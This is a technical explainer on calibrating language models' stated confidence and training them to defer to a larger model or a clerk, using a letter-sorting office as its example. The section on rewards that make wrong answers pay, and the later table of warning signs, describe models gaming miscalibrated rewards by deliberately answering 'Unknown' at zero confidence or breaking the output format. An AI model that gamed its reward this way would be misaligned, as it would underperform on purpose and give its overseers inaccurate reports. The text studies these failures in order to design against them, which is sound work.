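Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

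p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, the term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating the confidence, and it is zero when q equals p. At p = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average. Stating either 1.0 or 0.4 earns 0.40, because overstating and understating the confidence by the same amount carry the same penalty.

When the model's stated confidence equals its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p², so the reward still favors accuracy. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the expected reward from 0.49 to 0.64. The model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose, because an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets a reward of 0, and p² is never below 0.

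Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from more than one paragraph. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets, accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
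|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model in the second row states near certainty about everything, so its accuracy and ECE add up to 100%, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The classifier in the third row is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first one is right. RLCR did better with a single model but lost about one point of accuracy on HotpotQA.

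The advantage was smaller in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematical tests, while the separate classifier reached 0.78, and both had an ECE of 0.10. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's ECE was still 0.21 after training on HotpotQA and 0.25 after training on mathematics. An office that adds a new kind of letter can't assume that the model's confidence will be well calibrated for those letters.

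The RLCR model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and then its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its output shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. So most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward, and an office that needs short outputs can skip the analysis and still keep much of that improvement.

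TypeSafe AI's unpublished reward for Jev may resemble this one.

### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule. For a stated confidence q, it gives ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. If the developer adds this score to a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model with an even chance of being right that honestly states 0.5 earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. The model would earn more, ln 1 = 0, by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

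This happens because the log score has no lower limit, so the penalty for honest uncertainty can outweigh the reward for being right. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but too large a weight on it causes the same problem. With weight k, an honest model's expected reward is p − k × p(1 − p). For k = 2 and p = 0.4, that is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08, again less than the 0 for giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. A weight of 1 or less avoids the problem.

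*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to exploit such rewards. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 after training on a version of HotpotQA with two sources missing from each question. The questions are harder when a missing source is relevant.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
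|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| −Brier, without correctness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double Brier weight, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, because giving up raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 0.5, or below about 0.65 with the full log score. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. For the letter office's model, the obvious equivalent would be "none of these" with the lowest confidence on the scale.

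A developer who tests a reward only on routine letters could miss this problem, because it may not appear on easier data. On the original HotpotQA, with all sources present, accuracy was 65.1% with the double Brier weight and 65.7% with a reward for correctness alone. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the same double-weighted reward reduced accuracy to almost zero.

Some of the safe rewards penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. One that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. At p = 0.7, a model that states 0.7 earns 0.34 on average. Stating 0.9 instead lowers that average by 0.13, and stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05, whereas under RLCR either mistake lowers the average by 0.04. Models trained with rewards of this type were generally less overconfident. But although the hybrid is safe in theory, the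 small Qwen trained with it solved 33% of the easy problems in the difficult mathematics set, compared with 53% when it was rewarded for correctness alone. It is simpler for an office worried about overconfidence to train with RLCR and raise its cutoff.

A reward can also be based directly on the trade-off between risk and coverage, as Luo and colleagues proposed in 2026. Tan and colleagues point out that their reward is not a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't necessarily lead the model to state its true probability of being right.

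### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score to train only the model's confidence, so the model can't learn to give wrong answers for a higher score. The model first answers the question. The program then treats that answer as fixed text, and the model writes a confidence from 0 to 10. The program keeps the scaled confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

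Training Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA's short-answer questions lowered its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A small classifier trained on the model's internal states had a similar ECE of 0.019 but a lower AUROC of 0.817. The method also worked on four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, although less consistently. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.907, but its ECE was still 0.148.

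Results on unfamiliar questions were weaker. On medical examination questions, the Llama's ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On commonsense questions, its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64) but was no better calibrated (ECE stayed at about 0.29).

*ConfTuner* needs no reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, a program reads the probability P(c) that it gives each allowed confidence value c, and computes

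L = Σ P(c) × (c − z)²

Suppose the model chose local tax and has a 0.7 probability of writing "0.9" and a 0.3 probability of writing "0.6". If local tax is right, the loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.055. If it is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.675. The average loss is lowest when the model always writes the value closest to its true chance of being right. The formula also works with the office's uneven scale.

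This kind of training takes little compute. ConfTuner trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one answer each, in four minutes on four GPUs. Each Rewarding Doubt run used far more questions and took seven days on one GPU of the same type. The average columns below cover HotpotQA and four datasets that the models didn't train on.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE before | HotpotQA ECE after | Average ECE after | Average AUROC before | Average AUROC after |
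|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Ministral, 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |

The Qwen model remained very overconfident, even on the kind of question it was trained on. But its AUROC improved about as much as the Llama model's, so an office could still use its confidence to decide when to defer, after using labelled letters to correct the confidence values.

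### The same reward, from a range of cutoffs

The RLCR reward can also be derived from decisions about whether to accept an answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a user who accepts an answer only if its confidence reaches a cutoff t. An accepted answer scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a withheld answer scores 2t − 1. An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average if accepted, so accepting it is at least as good as withholding it exactly when p is at least t.

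The model doesn't know which cutoff the user will choose. If all cutoffs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average reward for an answer with confidence q is

2qz − q²

This reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, as in RLCR. So RLCR rewards a model for how well its confidence works on average across all possible cutoffs. An office that expects to use cutoffs between 0.7 and 0.95 could give that range more weight. But every cutoff needs some weight, because two confidence values get the same reward if no weighted cutoff lies between them.

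Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct method, in which they stated the cutoff in the prompt, varied it during training, and rewarded the model for answering only when it was confident enough. The model's refusals hardly depended on the cutoff, and it refused too often even when the cutoff was 0 and wrong guesses carried no penalty. This is a good reason for the letter office to keep its cutoff in a program outside the model.

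After training with the averaged reward on about 17,000 mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUROC of 0.902 and an accuracy of 39.5% on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Training for correctness alone gave an AUROC of 0.786 and an accuracy of 36.1%. GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, had an AUROC of 0.706 when simply asked for its confidence, but solved 68% of the problems.

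They also tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The abstract describes its calibration error as on par with that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a smoothed version of ECE, it scored 0.459, close to Gemini's 0.451 but well above Grok-4's 0.307. The small model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so this error implies that its average stated confidence was roughly 50%. It had learned to rank its answers somewhat better, but its stated confidence was far too high to take at face value.

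Some reinforcement learning methods also train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction at the end of the answer as the confidence, so the model's output doesn't need a confidence field. The critic's smoothed ECE on BeyondAIME was 0.061, against 0.177 for the stated confidence. On SimpleQA the critic's error was higher, at 0.665 against 0.459. The critic may therefore suit an office whose letters change little, if the office keeps the critic after training.

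### A probability for each option

RLCR trains the model on one answer and its confidence at a time, so nothing requires its confidences in mutually exclusive answers to sum to at most 1. The model could send the tenant's letter to local tax with 0.7 confidence in one run and to benefits with 0.6 in another, although only one unit can be right. When Damani and colleagues added up their model's confidences in different answers to the same question, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on unfamiliar data.

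Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train the model to write several answers in one output, each with its own probability. For K answers, the reward is

R = (number of right answers) − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − zᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the probability stated for answer i, and zᵢ is 1 if that answer is right. If only one answer can be right, a separate part of the reward keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1 or below.

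Suppose the office's model lists local tax with probability 0.6 and benefits with 0.35. If local tax is right, the reward is 1 − (0.16 + 0.1225) / 2 = 0.86. If benefits is right, it is 1 − (0.36 + 0.4225) / 2 = 0.61. If neither is right, it is −0.24. Most of the reward therefore comes from having the right unit anywhere on the list, and the rest from giving it the higher probability.

This is the closest training has come to rewarding a model for weighing its options. In one published example, the model considers tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis in its reasoning and gives them confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. But the reward depends only on the final list and its numbers, so a model could get the same reward even if its reasoning had no influence on either.

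Puri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give three answers. They compared it with a model trained with ordinary RLCR, which they sampled three times.

| Task | Right answers per set, three samples | Right answers per set, one list | Tokens, three samples | Tokens, one list | First answer right, single-answer training | First answer right, list training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
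| Medical diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1,378 | 510 | 55% | 43% |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.22 | 0.27 | 1,782 | 622 | 17% | 19% |
| Short programs | 0.89 | 1.38 | 518 | 251 | 27% | 48% |

The lists contained more right answers and used at most half as many tokens. But in medical diagnosis, where several answers can be right, the model's first answer was right much less often than after single-answer training. That would make list training a poor choice for an office that acts on the first answer and shows the list only to clerks. Such an office should compare the accuracy of the first answer before and after list training.

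The method has no advantage when there are only five possible values. If the model lists all five, exactly one is always right, so only the Brier part of the reward can vary. The model then learns what an ordinary classifier learns from a Brier score, which a typed decision model would learn more easily. Training on lists is more useful when the model has to propose its own options.

### Why models keep stating the same few numbers

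Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a weakness that affects all these methods. They sampled ten responses per question from three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence. They call this initial tendency the confidence prior.

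The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 kept this habit after RLCR training on mathematics. The training lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The reason lies in how reinforcement learning updates the model. Let πᵢ be the probability of writing confidence value i, uᵢ the expected reward for writing it, and J the average reward over all values. The update to that value's score is proportional to

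πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

Suppose a choice has a 60% chance of being right, but the model writes "0.9" in 99% of its runs and "0.6" in 1%. Writing "0.6" scores 0.09 more on average. The update toward "0.6" is its probability times its advantage over the model's average score, which is 0.01 × 0.089, or about 0.0009. If the model wrote each value half the time, the update would be 0.5 × 0.045 = 0.0225, which is 25 times as large. Sampling also slows learning, because in 92% of groups of eight runs the model would write "0.9" every time, and the training program would have no other value to compare it with.

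ConfTuner's loss avoids the sampling because it uses all the confidence values at once. But its update contains the same factor πᵢ, so the probabilities of rare values still change slowly. This might partly explain why ConfTuner's Qwen model stayed so overconfident.

The rewards also offer little for telling letters apart. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the letters and a 60% chance on the other half. These are the average RLCR rewards:

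| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1.0 on every letter | 0.500 |
| 0.75 on every letter | 0.5625 |
| 0.9 and 0.6, as appropriate | 0.585 |

A model can get almost three quarters of the possible gain by giving every letter the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The ECE over all letters is then zero, but the AUROC is 0.5. The last 0.0225 comes from matching the confidence to each letter, which makes it useful for deferral, but this gain is small compared with the random variation in reward from one letter to the next. A model can therefore collapse to one confidence value and lose very little reward.

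Models don't always get stuck like this. RLCR raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.69 in the HotpotQA experiment, where missing paragraphs may have made uncertainty easier to recognise. After training with Rewarding Doubt, the Llama's confidence values spread over a much wider range, and the log score's heavy penalties for confident mistakes may have helped.

Wang and colleagues recommend a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, which they call CalibSFT:

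1. The original model answers each question 50 times.
2. A program gives each response a target halfway between the share of right responses and its own result. If 75% of the responses are right, a right one gets 0.875 and a wrong one 0.375.
3. The developer draws the same number of responses for every target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. Fine-tuning trains the confidence on all responses, but the reasoning and answer only on right ones.

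Supervised training doesn't have this weakness, because its update for the target value is proportional to 1 − πᵢ, so it is largest when the model rarely writes that value. Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods across 16 test sets, with comparable accuracy. The equal numbers per target distort the average confidence at first, but the later training on letters in their natural proportions can correct it.

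A supervised stage can also make the model less accurate. Damani and colleagues tried a short one before RLCR, using 500 mathematics problems with analyses of uncertainty written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that the model lost some of its earlier knowledge. Training on the small model's own responses, as CalibSFT does, is probably safer, but the office should check accuracy after this stage too.

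### A recipe for the letter office

For a model that sorts letters without written reasoning, the office probably doesn't need reinforcement learning. It can proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on the first 2,000 letters, so that it learns to sort them and write the record.
2. Run the tuned model several times on a few hundred letters from the second set and count how often it writes each confidence value. If one value dominates, fine-tune it briefly on records with equal numbers of each value, and leave wrong choices out of the loss.
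3. Let the model sort all the letters in the second set, grade the choices, and train only the confidence with ConfTuner's loss.
4. Measure accuracy, ECE, AUROC and the Brier score on the 500 letters set aside for comparing versions. If the ranking is good but the values are off, leave the values for a fitted correction later.
5. Turn to reinforcement learning only if the sorting itself has to improve and the model sorts better when it reasons first. Use the RLCR reward with a weight of 1 on the Brier score.

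In the last step, the developer also has to set the reward for a record that breaks the format. On the office's scale, the lowest reward for a valid record is about −0.98, for a wrong choice at 0.99 confidence. If a broken record got 0, the model could avoid this penalty by leaving out a bracket. Bani-Harouni and colleagues gave −3 for a broken format, while all other rewards lay between −1 and 1.

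The average reward can rise while the confidence becomes useless, so the developer should plot several other measures on the 500 letters during training.

| Curve | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on letters the model often got wrong before | it falls while easy letters hold steady | wrong answers have become profitable |
| Share of "none of these" with low confidence | it rises | the model is giving up on hard letters |
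| Mean confidence minus accuracy | it stays well above zero | the old habit of stating high values persists |
| AUROC | it stays flat while ECE falls | the model is only moving its usual value |
| Number of confidence values in regular use | it shrinks to one or two | the confidence is collapsing |
| Share of broken records | it rises | the penalty for them is too small |

If the AUROC stays flat, more reinforcement learning is unlikely to help, and the developer should go back to the second step. If accuracy on hard letters falls, the developer should check the weight on the Brier score, then return to the last version before the fall.

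The office should also leave one kind of letter, such as parking permits, out of training and plot the same curves for it. In the experiments above, calibration was usually several times worse on unfamiliar material than on the training task. The curves for the left-out letters show roughly how far the office can trust the model's confidence when a new kind of letter arrives.

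## Training the decision to defer

The office can use a reliable confidence value to estimate how likely the small model is to be wrong about a letter. The decision to defer also depends on the cost of a mistake, the cost of using the fallback, and how often the fallback is wrong. The office should defer when the fallback's expected cost is lower than the small model's.

Suppose a misdirected letter costs the office 10 units of money. The office now has two fallbacks, a clerk and a larger model that runs on the office's own machines.

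| Who decides | Price per letter | Chance of being right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0 | p | 10 × (1 − p) |
| Larger model | 0.5 | 90% | 0.5 + 0.10 × 10 = 1.5 |
| Clerk | 2.5 | 98% | 2.5 + 0.02 × 10 = 2.7 |

The small model's price is zero because it has already run by the time the program decides whether to defer. Its expected cost is below 1.5 when p is above 0.85, so the program should keep the small model's answers for those letters and send the rest to the larger model. The clerk makes fewer mistakes than the larger model but costs more overall. She becomes the cheaper fallback only if the larger model's accuracy, a, falls below 0.78, where 0.5 + 10 × (1 − a) exceeds 2.7.

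In general, if an error costs E and the fallback charges c and is right with probability a, deferring is cheaper when

p < a − c/E

For the larger model, this gives 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. If the clerk were the only fallback, the result would be 0.98 − 0.25 = 0.73.

### How good the fallback is on this letter

The larger model's 90% accuracy is an average over all letters, and the model may do much better on some kinds than on others. For example, it might get 95% of letters about rent and tax right, but only 60% of those that cite the office's internal form numbers, because it has had no access to the forms.

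| Letter | Small model's confidence | Cost if it decides | Cost of larger model | Cost of clerk | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent and tax | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 | larger model |
| Form number | 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 | small model |
| Form number | 0.65 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 | clerk |

A single cutoff of 0.85 would send all three letters to the larger model, which is the worst choice for the two with form numbers. No improvement in the small model's calibration would fix this.

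Even if the office knows of no such weak spots, the larger model's average accuracy can overstate its accuracy on deferred letters, because letters that are hard for the small model are often hard for the larger one too. If the larger model gets 90% of all letters right but only 75% of the deferred ones, each deferral to it costs 3.0 on average, which is more than a deferral to the clerk. So the office should measure the larger model's accuracy on the letters that the small model would defer.

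### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) trains a model to take the fallback's accuracy into account when deciding whether to defer. In its example, a model that detects melanoma can pass a patient to a doctor. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so an ordinary reject option would pass those patients to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these melanomas, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

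Older methods charge a fixed penalty for every rejection. Madras and colleagues charge the loss that the fallback incurs on that particular case:

total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × fallback's loss]

where s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides. They prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the fallback's loss is the same on every case, for instance because it is always right. The reject option is therefore a special case of learning to defer.

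They compared two ways to decide when to defer. The first applies cutoffs to the trained model's score, so it treats all cases with the same score alike. The second trains a gate, an additional output that depends on the case as well as the score. The gate can keep the letter with the form number and defer the one about rent, even if their scores are the same. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to obtain.

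*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad and deferring carries no penalty. The model should give its most probable answer, but defer when the probability of that answer is no higher than the fallback's chance of being right on this case. This is the office's rule with c set to zero.

A program cannot train a network on that rule directly, because the number of errors changes in jumps and gives no direction for improvement. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth surrogate loss. The network gets one extra output, "defer", next to the possible answers, and a softmax turns all the scores into shares q that add up to 1. For a case with right answer y, the loss is

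L = −log q(y) − [fallback was right] × log q(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the fallback was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training therefore always raises the share of the right answer, but raises the share of "defer" only on cases the fallback got right.

Take a kind of letter for which local tax is right 60% of the time, benefits 35%, and other answers 5%. These are the shares that minimise the loss:

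| Fallback's accuracy on such letters | Local tax | Benefits | Others | Defer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.47 | defer |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.33 | local tax |

Each share is the true probability divided by 1 + a, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the fallback is more likely to be right than the best answer. Mozannar and Sontag call such a loss consistent, meaning a network flexible enough to minimise it will make the best decisions.

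To recover the confidence of 0.60 for local tax, the program has to divide its share, 0.32, by 1 minus the share of "defer". The fallback's accuracy is the share of "defer" divided by the same number, here 0.47 / 0.53, or about 0.9. With imperfect training, the formula can give an impossible accuracy, such as 150% when the share of "defer" is 0.6. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) proposes a different consistent loss that treats each output as its own yes-or-no question, so the outputs don't have to add up to 1.

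A more general version of the loss builds the penalty for deferring into the network during training. It weights the log share of each action by how far that action's penalty falls below the highest penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 for sending a training letter to a wrong unit and 0 for sending it to the right one. If the larger model sorted the letter correctly, deferring has a penalty of 0.5, so the weights are 10 for the right unit, 9.5 for deferring and 0 for each wrong unit. If the larger model got it wrong, deferring has a penalty of 10.5, so the weights are 10.5 for the right unit, 0 for deferring and 0.5 for each wrong unit.

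### Training the two parts together or apart

A simpler method leaves the sorting model as it is. The developer trains a second model to predict how likely the fallback is to be right, and a program compares this with the sorting model's probability of being right. Mozannar and Sontag show that this also leads to the best decisions if both models are flexible enough. Otherwise it can fail, as in their example of a classifier that can only separate classes with a straight line. The cases form two groups, and no single line can separate the classes in both. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and a line would suffice for the smaller one. A classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither. With joint training, it can learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

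*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) studied this gap. Its theorem covers the worst case, and the results of an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were consistent with the theorem. The letter office's model is less restricted than a straight line, so it has less to gain from joint training. The more a jointly trained model specialises in the letters it keeps, the worse its guesses on the deferred ones may become. The office wanted those guesses for the clerk's list and for later checks. Joint training would also mean retraining the small model whenever the larger one was replaced.

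Developers can increase the specialisation with a setting α, which changes the weight of the right answer on cases that the fallback also gets right. Verma and Nalisnick point out that the loss is consistent only when α is 1.

With two fallbacks, the network needs two "defer" outputs, and *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends both losses to this case. But the guarantees assume a network that can represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that these losses lack a stronger property called realizable H-consistency. Even if a family of networks contains one that sorts and defers perfectly, minimising the loss within that family may not find it. The weaker guarantee is therefore not very reassuring for a small model, which can represent only a limited set of rules.

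### What the fallback has to label

All these methods require the fallback's decisions on the training letters, as well as the right answers. The larger model's decisions are easy to get. Running it on the 2,000 letters the office set aside for training the confidence costs 1,000 units at the prices above, as much as 100 misdirected letters.

Clerks are more expensive and harder to learn from. Having them sort the same 2,000 letters would cost 5,000 units. If two clerks each sort 200 letters and are right 98% of the time, each makes about four mistakes, far too few to show which letters they find difficult. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* proposes choosing which cases people label so that fewer labels are needed, although its guarantees apply only if a perfect combination of model and deferral rule exists. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from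 many people, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes.

The archive can also make the clerks look perfect. If the developer uses the unit to which a clerk sent each letter as the right answer, the clerk is right by definition, and learning to defer becomes the older reject option with a constant penalty. The office needs separate records of the clerk's first choice and the unit that finally dealt with the letter.

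A reasonable compromise is to predict the larger model's accuracy for each letter and assume the clerk's accuracy is always 98%. The program then computes the expected cost of each of the three options and picks the option with the lowest.

### A cutoff on trained confidence

The most common design for language models compares the small model's confidence with a cutoff and does not use the fallback's labels. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, COREA. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence. If the confidence is below the cutoff, the question goes to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

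They trained the small model by reinforcement learning on 16,000 mathematics problems, with a reward for correctness, a reward for the format, and a penalty equal to the distance between the stated confidence and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. RLCR, by contrast, compares each confidence with the result of that single attempt. They also trained the larger model, so that it stayed clearly better than the small one. These are the results on 500 new problems from the same collection:

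| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Cost against the large model alone | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 69.0% | | 100% |
| Stated, trained for correctness only | 57.6% | −82.0% | 1.0% |
| Separate router that reads only the question | 61.4% | −48.5% | 35.6% |
| Classifier on the small model's internal states | 63.3% | −35.7% | 41.7% |
| Stated, trained with a Brier score | 66.3% | +2.5% | 72.5% |
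| Stated, COREA | 67.5% | −6.7% | 59.9% |

The model trained only for correctness is so overconfident that it almost never defers. The system with the Brier score costs more than using the large model for every question, because the small model runs on every question and then defers almost three quarters of them. COREA's saving is also small on these problems. Its small model costs about a quarter as much as the large one, and the large model's answers to deferred questions cost about 13% more than its average answer, presumably because hard problems get longer answers.

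COREA did better on other datasets, cutting the cost by 21.5% on three mathematics sets and by 16.8% on two sets of science and commonsense questions, while accuracy fell by 1.7 points on each. A larger gap in size between the two models would increase the saving. But the systems in the table balance cost and accuracy differently, so COREA isn't simply better than the router or the internal classifier. Zhang and colleagues claim the best trade-off only for the upper range, where the whole system is 62 to 67% accurate.

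The study set the cutoff at the large model's accuracy, 0.69 on the problems in the table. By the office's rule, this is right only if the large model costs nothing. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 saved another 14%, or about 1,900 of the study's cost units per question. It also lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, which is 0.006 extra errors per question. The change is worthwhile unless an error costs more than roughly 22 calls to the large model. In the letter office an error costs as much as 20 calls, so a similar change would roughly break even.

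The trained model still wrote only a few distinct confidence values, so moving the cutoff changed cost and accuracy in jumps. Self-REF's confidence token, which a program reads as a probability, gives a finer scale for the same kind of cutoff.

### A label that means "defer"

The small model can also learn deferral as one of its answers. Chandrasekaran's encoder answers YES, NO or TBD, where TBD means it defers. Its training set of about 419,000 examples came mainly from datasets of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. Chandrasekaran changed the label "follows" to YES, "contradicts" to NO, and "neither" to TBD. For example, a report that a manager approved one new project doesn't establish that the manager approved all new projects, so the label is TBD.

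The model got 82.6% of 44,597 test cases right. It answered YES or NO in 20% of the cases where it should have answered TBD, and deferred in 9% of the cases it should have decided. When it wrongly answered YES to a TBD case, its mean confidence was 0.74, so a moderate confidence cutoff would miss many of these errors.

These labels mark cases where the text lacks the evidence for an answer, which doesn't mean that a fallback would do better. A larger model that reads the same two sentences should also answer TBD. The labels contain nothing about the fallback's accuracy or price, so the model can't have learned the office's rule from them.

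There is also little evidence that training a model to answer TBD works better than deferring when its confidence falls below a cutoff. Chandrasekaran reports that the macro F1 score, the average over the three classes, falls from 0.825 to 0.495 when the model must choose YES or NO. But this comparison still scores the model on TBD, which it is not allowed to choose. A better comparison would be with a model trained only on YES and NO, with its low-confidence answers counted as TBD, but the reported baselines don't include one.

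For the office, the approach fits two reasons for deferral, that a request is unclear and that only an officer may decide it. Both depend on the letter's content, so a clerk can label them once and the labels stay true when the office changes models. "Unsure" depends on the small model and its fallback, so its label goes out of date when either one changes.

### Putting a price on deferral in the reward

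In reinforcement learning, deferral becomes an action with its own reward. Suppose a right choice earns 1, a wrong one −3, and a deferral 0.2. If the model is right with probability p, choosing a unit earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3

If a correct choice is rewarded with 1, a wrong choice with −3 and a deferral with 0.2, a model whose choice is correct with probability p has an expected reward of p − 3(1 − p) for deciding. This exceeds 0.2 when p is above 0.8, so the model gets the highest expected reward by deferring below 0.8 and deciding above it. In general, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice, −w for a wrong choice and d for a deferral, the cutoff is (d + w) / (1 + w).

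The developer can calculate these numbers from the office's costs. If the reward is 1 − 0.4 × cost, a right choice earns 1 and a wrong one, which costs 10, earns −3. Deferring to the larger model costs 1.5 on average, so it earns 0.4. The cutoff is still 0.85.

It is easy to set the wrong penalty for deferring. Suppose the model's chance of being right ranges from 0.55 to 0.97 across letters.

| Right | Wrong | Defer | Defer below | What the model learns to do |
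|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.2 | 0.80 | defer the less certain letters |
| 1 | −3 | 0.4 | 0.85 | defer somewhat more of them |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never defer |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | never defer |
| 1 | −3 | 0.9 | 0.975 | always defer |

With the fourth row's rewards, the model would never defer any of these letters, because its confidence is always above the cutoff, even though the row penalizes mistakes and treats deferral as neutral. The opposite mistake is to reward a correct final answer equally, whoever gives it, with no penalty for deferring. Deferring to the larger model then earns 0.9 on average, so if errors carry no penalty either, the small model should defer every letter on which it is less than 90% sure.

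Even with the right reward for deferring, training the model to defer can fail if it starts too early. A model that sorts 60% of letters correctly earns an average of 4 × 0.6 − 3 = −0.6 per letter by choosing and 0.2 by deferring. It may learn to defer every letter before it has learned to sort, and then it gets no more practice at sorting. The developer should therefore train sorting first. A model that almost never defers at the start may not learn to defer, because training can only reinforce actions that the model sometimes takes.

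### Learning when to ask

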